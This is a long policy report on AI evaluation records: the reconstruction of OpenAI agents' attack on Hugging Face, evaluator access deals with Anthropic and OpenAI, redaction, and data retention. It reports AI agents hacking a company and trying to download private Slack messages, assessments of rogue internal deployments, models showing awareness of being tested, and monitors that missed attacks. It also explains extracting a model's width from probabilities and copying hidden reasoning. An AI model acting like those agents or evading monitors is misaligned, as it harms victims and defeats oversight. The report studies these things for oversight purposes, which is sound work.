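During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left pieces of their code in almost a million public shortened links. Engineers from the startup Parse, with researchers from Palisade Research and other organisations, collected the links and reassembled the code. They describe their findings in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September. They also released a searchable viewer and a dataset of more than 80,000 reassembled pieces.

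They withheld:

- all credentials
- personal information
- specific details of Hugging Face's infrastructure
- usernames and repository names, at Hugging Face's request
- the names of the link-shortening services
- any material they had not decoded and so could not review

Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in July, so withholding them was mostly a precaution. The service names may matter more. The original links had stayed public for more than two months, and anyone who knew where to look might have been able to read the unredacted versions.

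The researchers published many of the agents' techniques but withheld details of the target. Evaluators do nearly the reverse in biological reports, where they describe the threat and withhold the technique. Publishing the techniques makes sense here because defenders can fix a software vulnerability once they know about it. Hugging Face had already released details of the attack, "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

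The links show what the agents tried to run, but often not whether it worked. For example, the agents tried to search and download Hugging Face's private Slack messages, but DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* says it is unclear whether such attempts succeeded. The links also don't include the agents' chains of thought, which Wijk and colleagues could read at OpenAI.

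OpenAI had no control over what the researchers published. The researchers told the company about their findings one day before publication. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what its own investigation had found, and said it had not known about this list of links. The public therefore has a check on the attack records from Hugging Face, the victim, as well as from OpenAI.

Two days earlier, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had published a second reconstruction, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, based on the public records of a web security service. It traces agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident, and links at least some of it to OpenAI's agents. If a developer's agents have reached the internet, withholding its own transcripts may not keep an incident secret.

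### How word probabilities reveal a model's width

Some records can be used to work out trade secrets with simple algebra. For example, in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a method for calculating a model's width from its word probabilities.

Call the width d, and call the last layer's output for one position h, a list of d numbers. The model multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one score for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

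z = W h

W has v rows and d columns. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, v is about 128,000 and d is 8,192. All 128,000 scores are mixtures of the same 8,192 numbers, so they cannot vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and four tokens, whose scores are h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂.

| Prompt | h (hidden) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
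| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 5) |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that C is twice A minus B:

2 × (3, 1, 4, 2) − (1, 2, 3, −1) = (5, 0, 5, 5)

The scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of A and B, so the outsider has only two independent lists and the width is 2. With a real model, the outsider collects lists until each new one is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is the width, d. In matrix terms, the lists form the columns of Z = W H, and the rank of Z is at most d.

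Probabilities work almost as well as scores. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a constant c, which is the same for every token at that position. Subtracting one token's log probability from another's removes the constant:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (zᵢ − c) − (z₁ − c) = zᵢ − z₁

The differences are still mixtures of the same d numbers. Rounding errors make the count slightly less clear, but there is usually a clear drop after the last independent list.

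Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $20, they also recovered both models' output projection matrix, W, up to a change of coordinates. They found GPT-3.5 Turbo's width too, but left it out of their paper at OpenAI's request. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate of about 4,096 for that width the same month.

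The attack combined a feature that displayed the probabilities of the most likely tokens with one that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Those changes do not protect a stored record that already contains full probabilities. A 100,000-token run of the Llama model would contain about 12 times as many probability lists as an outsider needs to work out the model's width. A log with only the five likeliest tokens at each position would be much safer, though less useful to an auditor. The width is a fairly minor secret, since nobody could rebuild a model from it alone, and Meta already publishes it for Llama.

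### Copying a model from its reasoning

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A chain of thought is especially useful for this because it shows the student how to reach an answer. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, which at the time showed its reasoning to users. The student's score on a mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%.

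Most leading developers now hide the full reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether this prevents copying:

1. They collected full reasoning from an openly available model and summarised it in the style of a commercial one.
2. They trained an "inversion" model to expand a question, summary and answer back into detailed reasoning.
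3. They gave it the answers and summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows to users, and it wrote plausible reasoning to go with them.
4. They trained a student on the result.

A small Llama model trained on this invented reasoning scored 52.4% on the mathematics test MATH500. The same model scored 16.4% when trained only on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because training on short answers can damage a model. Meta reports that this Llama model scored 51.9% on a larger version of the test with no extra training.

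A second comparison is more convincing. A small Qwen model scored 31.6% on a set of science and mathematics problems after training on the invented reasoning, but 19.7% after training on reasoning from the weak open model that Zhang and colleagues had used to build the inversion model. Both versions were trained on full reasoning, so the commercial model's answers and summaries apparently contributed to the higher score.

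OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes the company's own comparison of two student models on cybersecurity skills. One learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries, answers and tool calls that users normally see. According to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the first student usually did better after initial training, but after further training the second did better except with the largest amount of computing power tested. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous skills. The results support a weaker claim, that a rival sometimes gains more from the exact reasoning than from what paying users already see.

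Graders' records need similar care. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people can also copy a model by getting it to explain in detail how it judges other answers. Evaluation archives may contain many such explanations if language models did the grading.

### The dispute over hidden chains of thought

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave several reasons for hiding the chain of thought from users. One was competitive advantage. Another was that it wanted the model to reason freely so that staff could monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This meant not training the reasoning to follow OpenAI's content policies, and the company did not want to show users the unfiltered result.

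Developers now put more emphasis on the risk of copying. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, and that models trained on this reasoning may gain dangerous capabilities without Claude's safeguards. It also says the reasoning can contain private information.

Developers send this reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block that the customer cannot read. The customer's software keeps the block and returns it with the next message, so the developer doesn't have to store it.

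Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 of these blocks from public code repositories and recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information. In some cases, people had removed private details from the visible text before sharing a log, but they remained in the encrypted part. The researchers had no originals to compare with their decoded text, although its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens that the providers billed for.

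This is an argument against using encryption to redact reasoning, and also against leaving reasoning in plain text where anyone can copy it. Deleting the encrypted blocks is the safest way to publish a log. On several recent models, Anthropic now restricts the use of each block to the account that created it and linked accounts. This protects shared logs, but it also prevents a researcher who receives another organisation's logs from continuing an old run with its reasoning intact.

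Researchers have two main objections to hiding the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not stop copying. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need the raw text to see whether a model recognises a test, because a summary may leave out the sentence that shows this.

If everyone could read a model's reasoning, public embarrassment could push developers to train the reasoning to look respectable, which would make it less useful for monitoring. That is a good reason to limit public access, but not to hide the reasoning from evaluators. The concern that readers could use the reasoning to train a copy of the model is also much weaker for evaluators, because a monitored reader who takes away a few dozen quotations has far too little text to train a model.

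### Checking a claim of secrecy

A developer may have an honest reason to withhold a record that would also embarrass it. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more, because they can't see the evidence that would settle the question.

According to Help Net Security, for example, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The public cannot examine the hidden reasoning to judge how serious this is, so readers have to rely on what the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a third organisation say, having tested the underlying model before release.

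An outside assessor can check part of a secrecy claim by reading the full version and stating whether the missing parts would change the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues did this for OpenAI's redactions. SecureBio does it for its own redactions and does not allow developers to hide poor results. Such a statement can cover only the records the assessor received. Labelling each redaction with a reason and a length, as in the STREAM example, at least lets readers spot a suspicious pattern.

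Claims about protection against copying have had less outside checking. OpenAI says attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI chose the automated attackers, and publishing their full methods could help real attackers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic achieved a 90% to 99% reduction in the amount of reasoning that copiers extracted. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller. Both companies could give their attack logs to an outside security team and publish its conclusions.

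### Actual harm and forecasts

No one is known to have learned to make a biological weapon from a released evaluation record. This is weak evidence that release is safe, since evaluators have mostly withheld the most dangerous material. Although the risk is a forecast, it is reasonable to withhold protocols because one mistake could do extreme harm.

There is better evidence that attackers exploit weaknesses in safeguards. OpenAI said in a company post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that a campaign to extract hidden reasoning began on 1 July 2026 and peaked later that month, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users.

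According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said the requests did not necessarily succeed. The paper by Panfilov and colleagues is dated 10 August, so it cannot have prompted the campaign. But other researchers had already shown that encrypted reasoning works outside its original conversation, and the attackers may have learned from their work.

Attempts to copy models also happen. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It is much less certain how far this improved any rival's model. Panfilov and colleagues found that, for certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced reasoning strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. They say this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* Moonshot has denied making Kimi K3 this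 way.

On the wider security consequences, the American think tank CNAS (2026) documents Chinese military work with DeepSeek's models, but its warning that copied cyber skills will strengthen Chinese hacking groups is a prediction.

All of these campaigns used the developers' ordinary products rather than released safety records. A large public archive could in principle also serve as training data. METR's public collection has 7,179 transcripts, several times the 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used, but it is poor training material because it mixes many models and deliberately includes cheating.

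## Access agreements between developers and outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check what a developer has withheld only if an agreement lets the evaluator read the full record and comment on it publicly. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential access for a joint assessment, and that autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host evaluators in their offices. These agreements cover material the public never sees, including raw chains of thought. They differ most in who controls what the evaluator may publish.

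### One assessment of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026 METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that runs inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
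2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four companies and sent them a draft a week before publication. It needed their approval for the confidential facts in the report but not for the report itself.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The assessment covered whole companies, including models that only staff could use. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

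METR could read the reasoning of the models it tested, but it seems to have relied mostly on what the companies told it about how they used and monitored agents internally. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the evidence about internal use and monitoring is closer to AL1, where evaluators get assertions, than to AL3, where they get transcripts.

A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR says that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected both this exit option and its own judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions.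 Its candour about these choices makes the report easier to trust, but the choices also mean that a lack of criticism of a company is weak evidence in that company's favour.

### The argument over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not explain how to carry it out.

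Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters. As late as 5 October, they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks said. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, one of the sources said.

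Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether major redactions were made.

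The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic has confirmed part of their account by admitting that it wants approval in some cases. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they matter more in safety evaluations because a company's trade secrets often include the facts that show how risky a model is.

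More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR also wrote that month that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

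### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme the next day. Reuters describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

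METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

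A strict reading of the architecture exclusion would rule out AL3's full access to internals, because a researcher who can see a model's activations at every layer can tell how many layers it has and how wide they are. METR could presumably still run probes through a tool that hides the raw activations, as the vetted researcher does in the earlier example.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is another early partner.

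Starting new evaluators on a narrow task is reasonable. SecureBio also handles the most hazardous information of any partner, so some prior review of its reports is justified. But the power to approve a whole report lets Anthropic block conclusions as well as hazardous details, and evaluators who hope to move up a tier have a reason not to displease Anthropic, which makes that decision. Anthropic could remove much of this problem by limiting redactions of first-tier evaluators' reports to the same limited list that applies to METR.

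### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to the post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

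METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let METR sample from relevant checkpoints and study training and evaluation transcripts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run and repeats its searches as it learns more. This is full re-analysis, because METR has access to both the raw records and the model. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, depends on an agreement about its scope.

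Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the question into whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

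Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment, and it is the hardest of the four to count as outside scrutiny.

The first table compares what the evaluators may see. The details of Apollo's records come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which again relays TechCrunch's reporting.

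| Arrangement | Records | Models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (METR and four companies) | Raw chains of thought, plus non-public information about capabilities, use and monitoring | Each company's most capable internal models | One month |
| Anthropic and METR, third tier | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Not itemised by Reuters | No end date in Reuters' account |
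| Anthropic and SecureBio, first tier | One chapter of a risk report | Those the chapter covers | Until the review is finished |
| OpenAI and METR | Training and evaluation transcripts, monitoring records | Relevant checkpoints from one training run | Not given in the terms Mowshowitz quotes |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Relevant code and data, results of training runs with available reasoning and rewards, flagged behaviour | Selected public and unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints | Four months |
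| OpenAI and Transluce | Raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many past transcripts, safety documents | A handful, at least one of them internal only | Six weeks from early December, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Internal models and systems" | Not given in the terms Mowshowitz quotes |

The second compares control over the work and its results.

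| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who decides redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, after discussion with the companies | METR, without approval of the report | Each company, for its own non-public information |
| Anthropic, third tier | METR chooses its methods and criteria | METR, without a veto | Anthropic, within narrow categories that METR can dispute publicly |
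| Anthropic, first tier | A narrow, agreed question | The evaluator, if Anthropic approves | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and METR | Both agree on the training run, then METR sets priorities | METR, after time for fixes under OpenAI's general principles | OpenAI may request them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
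| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI may request them, and Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire, as the work progresses | Not given in the terms Mowshowitz quotes |

### How redaction works

The developer reads the evaluator's report before release, marks what it wants removed, and discusses doubtful cases with the evaluator. How much information readers lose depends mainly on the permitted grounds for redaction and on whether the evaluator may talk about the redactions.

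Anthropic has limited what it may redact from METR's reports to narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and architecture, which are already off limits. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. OpenAI has promised Apollo that it will not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but such a promise is hard to check when the permitted grounds for redaction are so broad.

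Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor missed 41 of 50 simulated attacks, and the developer has the figures removed on security grounds. The published sentence might read "the monitor missed some attacks". METR's terms with Anthropic would let it tell readers that figures about the monitor had been removed and that it disagreed with this, as long as it did not reveal the figures.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future. During the same weeks, researchers from both organisations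 were also at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, under terms that let them comment on redactions.

METR includes a redaction summary statement in its reports. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it states that, except where noted, companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This warns readers quickly about a serious omission, but METR judges what counts as important. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without causing it to qualify the statement. In the monitor example, the statement could stay unqualified if the figures were removed, because METR could still conclude that the monitor is unreliable, but readers would think very differently of a monitor that missed 41 attacks than of one that missed five.

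Readers can judge a review better when the evaluator marks which conclusions were influenced by unpublished evidence. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate each place where this evidence had influenced its view, so readers can discount those conclusions and keep the rest. METR (2026) also published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences, so readers can check whether contact with Anthropic softened the text.

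OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is one of seven principles it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal practice for security flaws, but it is harder to see what the public gains by waiting when an assessor finds that a model deceives its users, unless publishing the finding would help someone misuse the model.

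A separate rule covers information from employees. Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Retention therefore affects what an evaluator may publish as well as what it can find. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If the monitor's logs still exist, Apollo can find the gap and report it. If OpenAI has deleted them, Apollo can publish the fact only if OpenAI attests to it.

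Transluce can test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it, a restriction separate from the redaction terms. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives someone outside management a chance to act, but it keeps important information from the public. Under these terms, for example, a public report could not have discussed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

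### Guarding what evaluators receive

Developers are more likely to share records with an evaluator that can keep them secret. METR says that as of February 2026, before it had staff embedded at Anthropic, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. It labeled documents and chat channels with a prefix showing their level, so staff didn't have to remember it.

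METR's staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the company "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate its replies or see them, and METR's evaluation platform shows each researcher only the transcripts from models they have permission to study. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code that only the people on that project can open.

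Some rules cover less obvious leaks. Staff should not confirm that they lack access to a model, because someone who collects enough denials can infer which models they do have access to. They should also keep sensitive names out of calendar entries shown on meeting-room displays, and avoid betting on public prediction markets about matters they may have inside information about. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

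METR also tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about what a company can or cannot do. The rule is sensible, since outsiders could read a sweeping statement as a hint about an unreleased model. However, it often leaves the people who know most about these companies less free than others to discuss them, even outside specific reports.

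The transcript permissions limit a leak to one project, but they also slow re-analysis. A researcher who suspects that several models share a fault needs permission for each set of transcripts. METR should probably keep an index of the transcripts, without their contents, so that researchers at least know what to ask for.

Most of these measures protect records on METR's own systems, but in an embedded assessment the records are on the developer's systems. In the July monitoring review, OpenAI staff accompanied the two evaluators on site, and their devices never left the building. Although this makes theft difficult, it can also leave the evaluator's notes, searches and intermediate results with the company being evaluated.

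Neither METR's description nor Transluce's published terms include a rule for returning or deleting records when an engagement ends. If the records are on a developer's laptop, returning the laptop may be enough. Even then, it is unclear whether, or for how long, the developer will keep the underlying transcripts and the evaluator's working files, which anyone checking the evaluator's work later would need.

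The opposite problem arises when an evaluator tests a model over an interface. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that evaluators could request zero data retention. This keeps secret test questions from the developer, but it leaves the evaluator with the only transcripts. If a confidentiality clause requires the evaluator to delete them, only a score remains. An agreement could avoid this by requiring a named party or independent archive to keep a sealed copy until a set date.

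### Criticisms and the developers' answers

Most of the criticism has concerned OpenAI, because Altman's September promise set a high standard. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show what staff said to each other about a risk before any outsider asked. For much the same reason, Brundage and colleagues included emails and staff interviews in the evidence they proposed.

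Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem quietly through Apollo, even though its assessors work in the same building. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally.

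Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already made a public commitment. The stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to make other employees more cautious. The three researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, so their judgement of its motives calls for some caution. They are plainly right about the terms, since Transluce describes its own access as falling short of an employee's.

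OpenAI's Lama Ahmad says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on an intended follow-up with broader access. Raila's explanation is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the promise.

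According to Constantin's article, the priorities OpenAI published in September included having assessors check whether its teams had followed the conditions in a safety case, a structured argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices. OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase, so a later phase could include such a check.

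Critics also object that developers choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, says that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers too. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff on the ordinary grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and that it takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. This is better than letting the team under review make the final decision, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

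Apollo, METR and Transluce are credible evaluators, and OpenAI could have picked more lenient ones. Pressure on evaluators is more likely to come from the prospect of renewal, since one that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. METR's account of its own compromises suggests that such worries affect even a careful organisation. A public body that assigned evaluators, or at least guaranteed them a minimum term, would reduce this pressure.

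The size of the teams is another difficulty. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, calls the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for.

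A rough calculation supports Krell. Apollo's six people, working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, have 4,080 hours in total. By the earlier estimate, that is not quite enough to read the hacking transcripts in AISI's early study once, and a large training run produces far more text. The evaluators will have to delegate most of the reading to AI models, as Wijk and colleagues did, so computing power and the freedom to choose those models may matter as much as a few extra staff. OpenAI has agreed to cover Transluce's computing costs and to let it use some of its own tools.

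### Permitted access and access in use

An agreement can show that a developer has given permission, but not how quickly the records will arrive, whether they will be complete, or whether staff will answer questions frankly. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers got a nearly complete set of transcripts only on an unplanned third visit, and nobody could have predicted that from the initial terms.

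The newer agreements leave similar questions open. Transluce will receive "a large number" of past transcripts, but its agreement does not specify who selects them. If OpenAI selects them, Transluce could ask for a random sample, or compare the transcripts with a second set of records as Wijk and colleagues did. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has the right to dispute redactions publicly, which will be easier to assess once there has been a serious dispute.

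METR says its report on Anthropic will describe its scope, access and other limitations, as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's agreement lets it explain its conditions publicly. Transluce plans to disclose the most. It will list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, and it will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If METR and Apollo published the same kind of list, readers could compare how one developer treated three evaluators.

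## Retention periods in company terms, laws and court orders

An evaluator with the widest access still cannot examine records that the developer has already deleted. Developers publish fairly exact retention periods for customers' conversations, most often 30 days, but almost none for the test and training records that investigators relied on in 2026. Laws in Europe and the United States fill only part of that gap. These written rules show what a company must do or has promised to do, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether it deletes or keeps records on time.

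### Chats, API traffic and training data

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has de-identified the chat or has a legal reason to keep it. Anthropic also removes deleted Claude chats from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?* A temporary ChatGPT chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Files can last longer than the chats they appear in. For example, OpenAI keeps a file uploaded to a custom version of ChatGPT until the owner deletes that version, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

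Anthropic can keep chats for much longer, up to five years, if users let it train on them, according to an October 2025 copy of its terms. The longer period covers only chats that users start or resume after agreeing. OpenAI does not appear to publish a comparable limit. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app set a default of 18 months, which users could change, and a period of up to three years for chats that human reviewers had read.

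Businesses mostly use the models through an API, where Anthropic and OpenAI both automatically delete data after a set period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a retention period of 30 days for prompts and replies, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of the company's usage policy, and customers who have agreed to different terms. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days. It also stores the data that a customer's chosen features need, and some of that, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, stays until the customer deletes it.

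Under OpenAI's terms, its servers may keep some model internals for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same long prompt twice. These are encrypted key and value tensors, which are numbers that the network's layers computed while processing the prompt. The terms do not offer auditors access to them.

Companies can keep conversations longer if a safety system flags them. The 2024 version of Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep flagged prompts and replies from its consumer services for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for seven. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article, also gives two years for flagged content. If the seven-year figure still holds, Anthropic can keep the scores five years longer than the conversations they rate. Someone who finds in the third year that the classifier was biased against, say, medical questions could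 count the affected scores but could not reread the conversations to correct them.

### Test transcripts, training runs and old checkpoints

No major developer appears to have committed publicly to a retention period for its own evaluation transcripts or for the attempts its models make during training. OpenAI lists "evals" among its API features, with data kept until someone deletes it, but those are tests that customers build and run on its platform.

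The closest thing to a public commitment is Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. That would let a later investigator query a retired Claude model or recompute its activations from saved tokens. The promise does not cover checkpoints from the middle of training. Anthropic needed one to study why Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly, and it also needed an unfinished version of Opus 4.6. In both cases, it had either kept the weights by luck or followed an internal rule that it has not published.

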